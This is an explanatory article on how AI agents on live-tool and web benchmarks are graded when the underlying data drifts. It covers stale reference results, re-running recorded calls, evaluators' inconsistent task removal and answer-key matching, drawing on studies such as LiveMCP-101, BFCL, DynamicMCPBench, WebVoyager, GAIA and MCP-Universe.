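# Grading Whether AI Agents Completed a Task When Real-World Data Keeps Changing

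## What a grader compares, and why raw tool outputs are a poor standard

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. A tool is any program the model can invoke, such as a search engine, a calendar, a database, or a function that writes a file. The model calls a tool with some arguments, reads the result, chooses the next call, and stops when it judges the task finished. The agent's trajectory is the full record of a run, including the tool calls, their results, and the final answer.

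Many tools reach live services through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Developers used to describe each tool separately for each model provider. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common standard for finding and calling external tools while they run. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

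A grader decides whether the agent did what the user asked. It may be a few lines of code, a person, or another large language model (LLM), which is then called an LLM judge. Most graders compare the agent's work with a reference, such as a stored answer or a list of required facts. The reference for an arithmetic test stays correct forever, but the reference for a task that uses live tools may not, because prices move, people post and delete things, and services change their formats. This change over time in what tools and websites return is called drift. It can cause a false fail, where the grader rejects a run that a careful person would accept, or a false pass, where the grader accepts a run that a careful person would reject.

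*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets agents 101 tasks on live MCP tools. One of the easy tasks is simple enough to use as an example for every grading method. The user wants a text file listing the titles and web addresses of the five most recently opened unresolved issues in the Kubernetes repository, excluding pull requests. Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines. An issue is a bug report or request that someone files on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. The task comes with a reference plan, a checked sequence of tool calls that produces the correct result when it runs. This plan first searches GitHub for the repository's open issues, newest first and five to a page, then writes the titles and links to the file. The agent gets only the user's request and a pool of 76 to 125 tools, most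 of them irrelevant.

### What, who and when

Descriptions of grading methods tend to conflate three choices: what the grader compares, who does the comparing, and when the reference is created. The first choice has at least five options.

| What the grader compares | In the Kubernetes task |
|---|---|
| Tool outputs | The raw search result the agent received, against the raw result of a reference search |
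| Final answer | The finished list, against a correct list |
| Claims | Each fact a correct answer must contain, checked separately: this title, this link |
| Rubric criteria | Written requirements, such as "five entries" or "no pull requests" |
| Effects | What the agent changed: whether the file exists, under the right name, with the right contents |

Code can confirm that the file exists and match links character by character, but it does badly when the agent has shortened a title or used a table where the reference has bullet points. An LLM judge or a person handles those cases better. A benchmark builder can save the correct list in advance, a second process can fetch it while the agent is working, or the grader can fetch it after the agent has stopped. Most combinations of grader and timing are possible, so even a careful person may be grading against an outdated list.

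Yin and colleagues fault two other live benchmarks for relying on "subjective" LLM-judge rubrics without a verifiable correct answer. Their own grader is also an LLM judge, which awards scores from 1 to 5, but it is given a current result from the checked plan as a reference. Their criticism is therefore about what a judge has to compare with, not about the use of LLM judges.

Grading against a list of required facts about the result is both outcome-based and rubric-based. Outcome-based grading looks at what the agent delivered or changed, regardless of how it did so. Rubric-based grading uses a written list of criteria, which may concern the result, the process or both. For example, the grader of the Kubernetes task might check that the file exists, that it has five entries, that every entry is an open issue and not a pull request, that each link leads to the issue named beside it, and that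 no newer open issue is missing. This list is a rubric, and because every item concerns the result, the grading is also outcome-based. If the list also required the agent to search GitHub before answering, it would still be a rubric, but it would grade part of the process too.

### Drift, other routes and the last mile

Raw tool outputs are a poor standard, as the Kubernetes task shows, although they do have some advantages. They are already in the trajectory, they have a regular structure, and code can compare them with little computation.

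Suppose a benchmark builder runs the reference search on Monday evening and saves the result: issues A, B, C, D and E, newest first. Overnight, users open two more, F and then G, and a maintainer closes B. On Tuesday a correct agent receives G, F, A, C and D. Only three of the five saved issues remain, all in new positions. A grader that compares the two outputs would fail this agent, even though it made no mistake, and would pass an agent that returned a cached copy of Monday's list.

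Raw output can also change while the right answer stays the same. GitHub's search results include the number of comments on each issue and the time of its last update, so one new comment changes the output even if the same five issues are still at the top. The builder can strip out such fields, but that means deciding which parts of the output matter to the user, which is close to comparing answers or claims. Yin and colleagues concluded that fixed answers of any kind are unreliable when the services are live, though how quickly they go out of date varies a good deal with the data.

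A fresh reference search would fix most of this, but it would not help with an agent that reaches the right list by another route. One agent might fetch the twenty newest issues and keep five. Another might use a tool that returns issues and pull requests together, then filter out the pull requests. Their raw outputs differ from those of the reference search, but their files can be identical to the reference file. Yin and colleagues say their plan is not the only correct path, and their experiments support this. Their longest plan has 15 tool calls and the average is 5.4, yet success rates kept rising when they raised the limit on an agent's run from 15 rounds to 25, with one or more calls possible in each round. They found that agents spent the extra rounds recovering from errors and deliberating redundantly, even in tasks they solved. A grader that required a counterpart for every tool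 output would penalize an agent for correcting its own mistake.

Comparing search outputs also fails to catch mistakes the agent makes after the last tool output. An agent can run the right search, receive the right five issues, and then attach each title to its neighbour's link, drop an entry, or finish without writing the file. The comparison would still give it full marks. Yin and colleagues use the term "output parsing error" for this type of failure, in which the tool returns a correct result and the agent misreads or mangles it. They describe it as a persistent "last-mile" problem across the models they tested in 2025, particularly when the agent had to extract details from JSON, the structured text format in which many services reply. This is probably the most damaging objection. Fetching fresh data deals with much of the drift, and looser matching can allow for other routes, but no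 comparison of search outputs checks the text that the user will read.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard compared executed calls

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one of the best-known tests of tool calling (also called function calling), once graded by tool output. It comes from the Gorilla project at the University of California, Berkeley. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard test existed before theirs, partly because it is hard to judge when a call is valid. Their main method checks the structure of a call without running it. It parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which breaks it down into function name, arguments and values.

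The leaderboard also had executable categories. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), IBM's report on one of the models in the ranking, explains that the execution score compared the output of a model's call with the output of the reference call. It covered ordinary functions and REST APIs, services that a program reaches by web request. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives a sample record. The user has a die that shows a six 60% of the time and wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The record contains a function for binomial probabilities, a reference call with the arguments 20, 5 and 0.6, and the matching rule "exact_match".

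The reference stored in that record is a call rather than the number it returns. The builder specified the call in advance, and a grader can run it at any time to get the result. Here the result is about 0.0013 and will be the same in any year, so exact matching works well. Exact matching would be unreliable for an exchange rate, because two identical calls a minute apart may return different figures.

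Grading by execution could also change which model scored higher. In the June 2024 ranking that the Granite report reproduces, the Gorilla project's own model scored 89.38 on syntax-tree matching and 81.55 on execution, while IBM's model scored 84.11 and 86.50. The two tied overall at 84.71. The syntax-tree and execution scores came from different test items, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the grading method alone.

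The executable categories were hard to maintain because they relied on live services. The Granite report describes "significant brittleness" in the REST category, caused by unavailable services and limits on the number of calls. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, a guide to running the test, calls for at least four API keys (access codes that a service issues to its users), including one for exchange rates and one for a film database. Release notes from Gorilla (2025) list an update to the reference results for the REST category and a change that skips the executable categories when the keys are missing. ToolBench, another benchmark built on public APIs, had similar problems, so other researchers rebuilt it in a stable form.

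Skipping tests can also make scores misleading. According to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the package page for the March 2026 release, the summary scores count every category the user did not run as zero. That release includes a web-search category that requires a key for a commercial search service, so a model tested without the key gets a lower overall score even if it can search well.

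The executable categories have since become less common, though some evaluation packages still include them. EvalScope, another evaluation package, lists 17 tasks for the leaderboard's third version in its *BFCL-v3* documentation. None is in an executable category, although the text still describes running the calls. NVIDIA's guide to the same version still offers the executable categories, while Inspect Evals supports only the simplest executable set. Syntax-tree matching has lasted better for single calls. *Notation Matters* (2026), which ran part of the fourth version, credits it with avoiding the cost and variance of an LLM judge.

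For conversations of several turns, the third version introduced two checks, which EvalScope describes. One compares the state of the test environment, such as the contents of its file system, with the expected state at the end of each turn. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025), which used 197 of the 200 basic multi-turn tasks, stresses that success under this outcome-based grading depends on the final state and not merely on the sequence of tools. The other check is for tasks that only read information, such as a weather report or a share price. It searches the trajectory for the minimum necessary calls and allows extra ones, like listing the same directory twice. Both checks allow more than one route. But the check for reading tasks, as EvalScope describes it, covers only the calls, so an agent that looked up the right share price and then misreported it would still pass.

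### What raw outputs are still good for

A failing grade on the Kubernetes file doesn't show what went wrong, and the raw outputs are hard to replace for finding out. Yin and colleagues used trajectories to sort failures into seven types, most of which could plausibly occur here. If the trajectory contains no search, the agent overlooked the requirement, answered from memory, or kept planning and never acted. If there is a search, the agent may have used the wrong tool. It may also have passed a malformed argument, which makes the server return an error, or a valid but mistaken one, such as a search without the filter that excludes pull requests, which returns the wrong items. If the search output is right but the file is wrong, the agent made its mistake after the search.

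The breakdown matters because different errors need different remedies, and a success rate alone doesn't distinguish them. In that 2025 study, well-formed but mistaken arguments spoiled 16–25% of tasks for the strongest models and more than 40% for weaker ones such as GPT-4.1-mini. Malformed arguments were negligible for the leading models but spoiled 48% of tasks for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Yin and colleagues suggest that the Llama model had seen little MCP material in training, which targeted fine-tuning might fix.

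Raw outputs also help to separate an agent's mistakes from changes in the data. When the agent's list and the reference list disagree about an issue, the two search results and their timestamps will usually show whether somebody opened that issue between the searches. A builder who keeps these outputs can correct a false fail afterwards, which would be impossible with only the scores.

A narrower use of tool outputs is to decide whether two calls are equivalent. The reference search in the Kubernetes plan specifies descending order and page one. GitHub uses both by default when a search sorts by creation date, so an agent that leaves them out gets the same result from a call that looks different. *ComplexFuncBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 tasks about hotels, flights, car rental and attractions, allows for such cases with a grader that can compare the responses two calls return, as well as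 check whether the calls match exactly. If the grader judges the responses equivalent, it gives the agent the stored response to the reference call, and the run continues on recorded data.

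## Measuring how quickly reference results go out of date

Some tools' results change far more than others', and a builder can measure this before choosing a grader. The probability function from the Berkeley leaderboard will return the same number in any year, whereas the list of newest Kubernetes issues may change within a day. Most tools fall somewhere in between, and it is hard to guess where. In principle, the builder can find out simply by recording some successful runs, repeating the same calls later, and sorting the results.

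### Re-running recorded calls

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, did this across a large collection of MCP servers. They build their benchmark's tasks out of successful trajectories, so they already had recordings to repeat. A program sends each recorded call to the live server again and sorts the outcome, without a language model taking part. With the names slightly simplified, the main classes are:

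| Class | What happens when the program repeats the call |
|---|---|
| Identical | The call succeeds and the result matches the recording |
| Changed | The call succeeds but returns something different |
| Broken | The call fails because the interface has changed or the data it refers to has gone |
| Unattributable | The call fails and the cause is unclear |

The program skips servers that can change state, since repeating a call that creates a record could create a second one. It also sets aside tasks that need something missing from the tester's own machine, such as a password or a file. These calls never reach the live service, so they are not evidence of drift.

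Without the unattributable class, a builder would have to count every timeout as breakage. A server that doesn't answer may have closed for good or be busy for a minute, or the testers may have caused the failure themselves. In an earlier, smaller run, Kamiński and colleagues lost nine of ten Wikipedia trajectories because their own requests exceeded the site's rate limit. They then assigned each server's work to a single process, so that no server received two requests at once. They retried failed calls only once, and they note that telling dead services from flaky ones would take retries spread over hours.

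It also seems worthwhile for a builder to repeat each call within a minute of recording it. Differences that appear that soon, such as a new timestamp or request number, are mostly noise, and the builder can strip them out before looking for drift. Repeating the calls from the same country helps too, because a re-run from elsewhere can look like drift. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, point out that the sports site ESPN may show or hide whole sports depending on the visitor's location.

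### Results from 113 servers

Kamiński and colleagues reran 246 reference trajectories, up to three from each of 100 servers. Some trajectories also called other servers, so the results cover 113 servers. Of the 1,326 calls, 938 completed, 320 failed for reasons that could not be determined, 40 could not complete because something was missing on the testers' side, and 28 were for servers that the program skips.

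Of the completed calls, 33% returned an identical result, about 67% returned something different, and 0.4%, or four calls, broke for an identifiable reason. The broken share is a minimum, because another 320 calls failed for reasons that could not be identified. If all of those failures were permanent, 324 of 1,258 calls, or 26%, would be broken. Changed results would still outnumber broken ones by almost two to one, so a monitoring script that alerts only on errors would miss most of the drift.

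The averages hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Servers | Completed calls | Identical | Changed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 113 | 938 | 33% | 67% | 0.4% |
| Developer tools | 10 | 29 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Finance and markets | 16 | 74 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| AI and agent tools | 9 | 115 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Industry and business | 5 | 41 | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| Reference and knowledge | 6 | 48 | 27% | 73% | 0% |
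| Geography and weather | 6 | 30 | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Law and compliance | 27 | 432 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Government statistics | 4 | 61 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Science and health | 3 | 47 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| Other domains | 27 | 61 | 43% | 57% | 0% |

Developer tools did best, at 90% identical, because they mostly serve versioned content that people rarely rewrite, but that figure is based on only 29 calls. Scholarly and government sources that rank search results did worst, at 19–25% identical, probably because one new document can push every other result down a place. The security servers completed only 7 calls, too few to characterize them, and had 69 unattributable failures.

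The overall figure also depends on the mix of servers. Law servers supplied 46% of the completed calls, largely from one publisher's family of per-country servers. Some of those servers always returned identical results when calls were repeated, and others almost never did. Without the law servers, the share of identical results rises to about 38%. An earlier measurement on far fewer servers gave 36%. A share of roughly a third therefore seems fairly stable for this collection, but a builder whose tasks all use two or three servers should measure those servers rather than rely on the average.

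References go out of date at different rates, which also affects comparisons between agents. If one agent's tasks come mostly from government statistics and another's from developer tools, more of the first agent's references will be outdated. Kamiński and colleagues give this as a reason to score agents on recorded results instead of live ones.

Re-running the calls once shows what share of the results are still identical, but not how quickly they go out of date. To find out how long a reference lasts, a builder has to repeat the calls at several intervals, perhaps after an hour, a day, a week and a month, and see when the share of identical results falls too low for the intended grader. The figures will also vary from one set of re-runs to the next, and Kamiński and colleagues expect theirs would change if they repeated the calls a week later.

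### When a changed result changes the answer

Requiring an identical result is stricter than requiring the same answer. For instance, a new comment on a GitHub issue changes the search result but not the list the user wants, so the reference answer could still be correct for many of the changed results.

The share of outdated answers could still be higher than 67%, because an answer often depends on several calls. Trajectories in this measurement average almost four completed calls, and a relevant change in the result of any one of them is enough to make the reference outdated.

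Repeating calls exactly as recorded can also hide a change. Suppose an agent searches for the newest Kubernetes issue, finds issue A, and then fetches A by its number. A week later the search returns a newer issue, but the second call still fetches A and may return exactly the same text, even though A is no longer the right issue. The builder has to look at the whole trajectory to notice the change.

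A better check for changed trajectories is to rerun the reference plan, passing fresh values from each step to the next, and compare the new answer with the old one. For the Kubernetes task, that means comparing five titles and links and ignoring the rest of the search output. This takes more work than matching raw results, but it shows whether the answer itself has changed. Tasks that mention "today" or "next week" still need a separate check, because their answers can change while the data stay the same.

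### Grading the same work a month later

An agent's own work, like the reference, can go out of date before it is graded. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set agents 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. Their grader uses fixed criteria and checks factual claims against the current version of the pages that the agent cites. To measure the effect of delayed grading, they graded the same set of runs, covering all 77 tasks, three times. The mean score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30.

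The agent's work was the same each time, so it cannot explain the 7.6-point fall. Random variation in the grader probably doesn't explain it either, because when Huang and colleagues graded another fixed run of the 77 tasks five times, the total ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%. The most likely cause is that pages changed and no longer supported the agent's claims, for example after a shop raised a price or a hotel filled up. Huang and colleagues consider this sensitivity to page changes desirable, because a recommendation with last month's price is less useful to someone acting on it today.

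Most of the fall came early, at about 0.3 points a day over the first 20 days and half that over the next 10. Three gradings are too few to establish a curve, but a slowdown would make sense if prices and availability change first, leaving the more durable facts.

A modest drop in the mean score can cause a large drop in the pass rate. A task in this benchmark passes only if it scores at least 85% overall and no part of the work scores below 3 out of 5. Across the 19 configurations in the main ranking, 31.72% of runs passed at that cutoff, and 18.39% would have passed at a cutoff of 90%. If every score fell by five points, only the runs that had reached 90% would still pass, so about two in five passes would become fails. Real drift is less even, with large effects on some tasks and little or none on others, but a builder should still check pass rates as well as averages.

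Huang and colleagues also ran three configurations of OpenAI's coding agent Codex twice, 30 days apart, and graded each run promptly. The results showed no systematic decline, and the ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings (87.4%) held. The other 43 may have flipped because the web changed or because the agents were inconsistent. Averages over the whole set are therefore safer to compare across dates than results on single tasks.

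These experiments measure different things. Repeating recorded calls involves neither the agent nor the judge, so it measures any change in the tools' results, whether or not the change is relevant. Grading the same work again holds the agent constant and counts a change only if it affects the score. Fresh runs produce new work and new evidence, so a drop in their scores would suggest that the tasks had become harder or the agents worse. The old work lost points but the fresh runs did not systematically score lower, so the loss probably came from the delay before grading.

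A builder should grade live-web work soon after the agent finishes. If a team runs one agent in March and another in April, then grades both in April, the later agent has an advantage unrelated to its ability.

### How web tasks expire

Sometimes the task itself becomes impossible because a site closes, drops a feature or stops selling the product. Researchers have checked several times for such tasks in Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks released in 2023 with recorded human demonstrations. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) examined 780 Mind2Web tasks about a year after release and found that 96, or 12%, had completely expired. They discarded another 142 that were ambiguous or hard to annotate, which left 542.

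They then tracked those 542 tasks for three months. Seven expired, and the recorded steps for another 11 no longer matched the site, so 18 tasks (3.3%) were out of date. Software replayed the stored clicks and entries and reported any that failed, and a person checked the results. The team deleted the expired tasks and re-annotated the changed ones, with about half as much human work per task as the original annotation.

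That 3.3% is far below the 67% of results that changed on MCP servers, mainly because Pan and colleagues had already excluded tasks with specific dates or times and were checking whether the steps still worked, not whether the pages still held the same information. A task to find a game's user rating passes this check even if the rating changes every day.

A later study, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories. This count is broader than the 12% because it includes tasks that an agent could still complete by a new route, so the two figures can't be compared directly to measure how much expiry changed in a year.

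### What happens when evaluators remove tasks

WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 websites, shows what can happen when nobody maintains a benchmark centrally. Akkil and colleagues audited every task and compared how different teams had used them. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed. Some teams moved the dates forward, and many didn't say how. Teams also removed different numbers of tasks. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) removed some in *Fara-7B*, a report on a small web agent from Microsoft.

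| Agent | Tasks removed | Tasks left | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | None | 643 | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 3 | 640 | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 "invalid" | 635 | 85.8% |
| Fara-7B | About 48 "impossible" | About 595 | 73.5% |
| Browser Use | 55 "impossible" | 588 | 89% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number of "obsolete" tasks | Unknown | 83.5% |
| OpenAI Operator | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

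Teams also disagreed about which tasks are impossible. Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use removed were difficult but possible. Skyvern kept some tasks but made them easier. For example, it lowered the required rating for a chocolate chip cookie recipe from five stars to 4.5, so the agent doesn't have to go through several pages of results.

If an agent passes *s* of *N* tasks and the evaluator removes *k* tasks that it failed, its success rate rises from *s/N* to *s/(N − k)*. For example, an agent that passes 500 of the 643 tasks has a success rate of 77.8%. If the evaluator removes 55 tasks that the agent failed, the rate becomes 500 out of 588, or 85.0%, a gain of 7.3 points without any change in what the agent can do.

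How much removing 55 tasks changes the pass rate depends on how many of them the agent had passed. If it had passed them at its usual rate, the overall rate would have stayed near 77.8%. If it had passed all 55, the rate would have dropped to 445 out of 588, or 75.7%. A reader who knows only that an evaluator removed 55 tasks can't tell which of these happened. Browser Use's published score of 89% on 588 tasks is about 523 passes. Its score on the original 643 would therefore be at least 81.4%, which assumes that its agent failed every task the team removed.

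Removing an impossible task is still reasonable, since no agent could have passed it. If everyone drops the same impossible tasks, every score rises by the same factor (here 643/588, or 1.09) and the ranking stays the same. If only some teams drop them, the scores are not comparable. Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing impossible tasks from the benchmark and updating all earlier scores. Updating a score is easy if the evaluators published a result for each task, but usually impossible if they published only a percentage.

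Changing the dates is less drastic, but it can alter the difficulty. Awadallah and colleagues gave about 50 WebVoyager tasks new dates, such as moving a hotel search in Bali from January 2024 to January 2026. A distant date is harder than a near one for an agent that has to click through a calendar month by month. Akkil and colleagues avoided this by writing dates relative to the day of the run, so the hotel stay always begins 20 days ahead. They also replaced "open now" in a search for locksmiths with a fixed opening time of 10:00. Relative dates keep the task valid and the amount of clicking about equal, though a hotel search may still be harder in high season than in low season.

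### Policies for replacing and versioning tasks

Newer benchmarks tend to come with a plan for replacing outdated tasks. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and say they will replace any task that becomes outdated or infeasible with one of similar difficulty. They measure difficulty by the number of steps a human annotator needs, with up to 5 counted as easy, 6 to 10 as medium and 11 or more as hard. Replacing tasks this way keeps the size of the set and the balance of difficulty roughly constant. Difficulty is matched only approximately because, as Xue and colleagues note, the same goal can be much harder on one website than on another.

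Online-Mind2Web's replacement rule doesn't cover how to interpret an old score after the tasks have changed. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed policy in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* for KNOWS, their set of 110 tasks in which agents research a subject on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. They identified 23 web addresses and 20 tasks with reference data taken from websites, and they commit to checking these by hand at regular intervals. They will test automatic checks against the manual ones and switch only when the automatic ones are consistently accurate. If a site change makes a task much easier, harder or impossible, they will update or replace the task, record the change as a new version, and archive the old version so that earlier scores can still be interpreted.

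They modelled this policy on that of *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long search tasks. Its designers encouraged tasks whose answers change over time, so they wrote a rubric for each task instead of storing an answer that would need updating. The rubric can stay the same when a price or product changes, but it still needs attention if a website disappears or the request stops making sense.

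Another option is to give tasks an expiry date. Awadallah and colleagues designed the 609 tasks in their WebTailBench benchmark to remain valid until at least the end of November 2025, with possible updates afterwards. That date passed a year ago, so anyone reporting a new score on the original tasks needs to explain how they handled the expired ones. Some tasks also allow for changes by including instructions for what to do if a booking is unavailable, and an agent that correctly reports that an event is sold out gets full credit.

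The KNOWS approach seems the most useful of these for comparisons over months or years, because it combines repairs with archived versions. A benchmark that silently replaces dead tasks may stay realistic, but nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or easier tasks.

### What to report with a score

A score on live data should be reported with both the dates the agents ran and the dates their work was graded. In the EverydayBench experiment, the same work scored six points lower when it was graded 20 days later. If the grader uses stored references, the date the builder recorded them should also be reported.

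The report should name the version of the task set and list every task that the evaluator removed or rewrote, with the reason. A task count alone is better than nothing. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of tasks beside the scores it compares, including 595 for some WebVoyager results, and warns that evaluation methods differ between sources. Listing each task's result is better still, because readers can then recalculate each score on the tasks that all agents attempted.

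Finally, the report should state whether all the agents ran in the same time window and how long that window was. Awadallah and colleagues, for instance, say they accessed the OpenAI models in their comparison in October and November 2025. When a shared window is impossible, an evaluator can rerun one of the earlier agents alongside the new ones, with the same model version and settings as before. If the earlier agent's average over several runs has moved by five points, a newer agent's five-point lead over the old results is weak evidence of progress.

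## Comparing the final answer with a stored or freshly fetched answer

The simplest outcome-based grader suits questions with one short answer, such as a number or a name. The builder writes down the correct answer, called the key, and a few lines of code compare it with the agent's final answer. If the data can change, the builder must either choose questions whose answers stay the same or write code that fetches a new key at grading time.

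### Questions with lasting answers

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions for general assistants, with answers chosen to stay the same over time. Many of the questions involve browsing the web or reading files. One of the easier ones asks how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. The stored answer is 90, which is unlikely to change because the trial ended years ago.

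The instructions to question writers required answers that would not change over time, even if the source was deleted. Writers favoured sources likely to last, such as Wikipedia, and specified a date if the content might change. One question uses the butterfat standard for ice cream as Wikipedia reported it in 2020, and another asks about astronauts' time in space as of August 2023.

Rounding can also keep a stored answer correct when the source data changes slightly. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested a model on 27 of the easier GAIA questions. One is about how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The distance comes from Wikipedia, and the answer is rounded to the nearest 1,000 hours. At about 21 km/h over roughly 356,400 km, the run takes just under 17,000 hours, so an editor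 could change the distance by several thousand kilometres without changing the stored answer.

Two more annotators then answered each GAIA question independently. The team kept the question if all three annotators agreed, and otherwise repaired or removed it. Only 68% of the questions were good as first written. Mialon and colleagues estimate that writing and checking took two hours per question, or about 930 hours for the whole set.

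For *AssistantBench*, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) collected 214 web tasks that take a person at least several minutes, most of them based on searches that people had recently made. They removed tasks whose answers were likely to change soon and added dates to others. Even so, one of their example tasks asks which Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on Netflix in the US has the highest IMDb rating, and the answer could change whenever Netflix removes a film. The later *LiveAgentBench* (2026) uses the same approach, requiring answers that do not change over time and turning open questions into closed ones.

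However, many ordinary requests don't have lasting answers. In the Kubernetes task, a builder could ask for the newest unresolved issues "opened before 1 March 2025", but maintainers would keep closing them. Dropping the word "unresolved" would make the list more stable, but the user wanted issues that are open now. Mialon and colleagues admit that the extra details make some of their questions sound unnatural. They also expected GAIA to decay as web pages disappeared and answers leaked into training data, and suggested replacing broken questions every year.

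### Exact matching and partial credit

GAIA's grader normalizes an answer according to its type (number, text or list), then requires it to match the key. The prompt includes formatting rules, such as leaving commas and units out of numbers unless the question specifies otherwise. In one example, GPT-4 gives a restaurant chain's food sales as "$89706.00", and the answer counts as correct although the key has no dollar sign.

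Normalization can't fix every mismatch. The Kipchoge question asks for an answer in thousands of hours but also for rounding to the nearest 1,000 hours, so both "17" and "17000" seem reasonable. If the answer key has only one of them, the grader would fail an agent that gave the other.

AssistantBench gives partial credit instead. For text, it scores the overlap between the words in the answer and those in the key. For a number, where *A* is the key and *A′* is the agent's answer, the score is

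score = max{0, 1 − log₁₀(max(*A*, *A′*) / min(*A*, *A′*))}

An answer ten times too high or too low scores 0, and one that is twice the key scores 0.70. Partial credit makes sense for a hard estimate, but it is a poor way to detect outdated data, because an outdated price that is 10% too high still scores 0.96.

Partial credit also rewards guessing. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 Turbo with one worked example and no web access scored 22.2 out of 100, while the web agent that Yoran and colleagues built on the same model scored 11.1. The model without web access attempted 89.5% of the tasks, and the agent attempted only 35.9%. On the tasks each attempted, the agent scored higher, 30.9 against 24.8. Under exact matching, the overall scores fell to 8.3 and 5.5, which cut the gap from 11.1 points to 2.8. A builder who gives partial credit should therefore also report exact matches and the share of tasks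 attempted, as Yoran and colleagues did.

### What the final answer can't show

Once the answer keys exist, matching takes almost no work, and the same answer always gets the same grade. The agent may still answer differently each time, so one run per question isn't enough for a reliable score. Matching also lets the agent take any route to the answer. Mialon and colleagues saw no simple way to grade the different routes, so they didn't grade them.

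Comparing final answers doesn't show whether the agent found the answer or remembered it. GPT-4 without tools solved some GAIA questions for which the human annotators had used a browser, mostly because it had memorized the facts it needed to combine. It did so even though the question writers had to make sure that the final answer did not appear online in plain text. The difference matters to a builder who wants to know whether an agent can find current information, though a user may not care where a correct answer came from.

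Published answer keys make this worse, because a model may see them in training or an agent may find them on the web. Mialon and colleagues kept the answers to 300 questions private partly for this reason. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used the 165 public questions, on which its best agent scored 64.8%. A score on public questions is harder to interpret than one on private questions unless someone also checks the agent's trajectories.

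### Fetching the key at grading time

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Universe*, wrote 231 tasks for 11 MCP servers, including Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance. They graded them with code because an LLM judge's knowledge is static and some tasks need real-time data. That objection has much less force against a judge with a current reference, like the one in LiveMCP-101. Their checks, which they call evaluators, are of three types:

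| Type | Number | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 4 | Whether the answer has the required structure | The required fields are present |
| Static | 32 | Content that does not change, against a stored key | Goals a footballer scored |
| Dynamic | 48 | Content that changes, against data fetched at grading time | The price of a future flight |

One of their finance evaluators combines these steps. The agent has to report the date of an investment and the profit. The code checks that both fields are present and that the profit is a number, then compares the date with a stored one. It then recalculates the profit from the share's price history and accepts an answer within 0.5 of the result. For a US share, that is 50 cents, which is very strict for a $25,000 investment but loose for a $10 one.

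A dynamic evaluator for Google Maps doesn't need a key at all. In one task, the user is driving from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur and wants a stop that is either a gas station or a restaurant. The agent returns the name and Google's ID for the place, and the evaluator then does the following:

1. It sends the name to the search tool on the live Google Maps server.
2. It looks for the agent's ID among the results, and fails the agent if the ID is missing.
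3. It reads the place's listed types and passes the agent if one of them contains a type that the task allows.

This works when a task has several correct answers, since any suitable place can pass. In another task, the agent must name three companies whose net income has risen for two quarters in a row. Many companies could qualify, so grading against a stored list of three would fail most correct answers, but code can check whichever companies the agent names. The Google Maps evaluator checks only the type of place, so the task's other requirements, such as a rating of at least 4.2, need separate checks.

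Static evaluators are easier to write but can pass an agent that guesses. In one browsing task, the agent must say whether Manchester United won more matches than Fulham in the 2024–25 season, and a guess has an even chance of being right. Requiring both teams' totals would make a correct guess much less likely.

A correct answer can fail a format check. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 98% of these checks, OpenAI's o3 passed 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 51%. Some failures were real mistakes, as when o3 copied the format instructions instead of answering. But an agent that puts the right price in the wrong field makes a much smaller mistake than one that finds the wrong price. It helps to report format failures separately, especially because comparisons with human graders suggest rule-based checks tend to undercount success.

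### The cost of dynamic evaluators

Luo and colleagues say their approach takes "much heavier human labor" than using an LLM judge. They wrote the evaluators by hand, and other team members checked each one for feasibility, ambiguity and correctness. But the 231 tasks needed only 84 evaluators, because the same function can check different shares or different types of place. A builder whose tasks follow a few patterns can therefore reuse evaluators, but one with a hundred unrelated tasks may have to write nearly a hundred.

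Fetching fresh answers also requires maintenance because live services fail, as they did for the Berkeley leaderboard. One of the GitHub evaluators checks whether the agent created the required branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). If GitHub's server returns an error, the evaluator reports that the branches don't exist and fails the agent. Marking the run as ungraded and trying again later would be better.

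Fetching the answer key through the agent's own tools can also hide errors in the data those tools return. If the Google Maps server lists a closed restaurant as open, for example, both the agent and the grader may treat it as open. Checking against an independent source would catch some of these errors, but that source may define or round values differently.

### How much tolerance to allow

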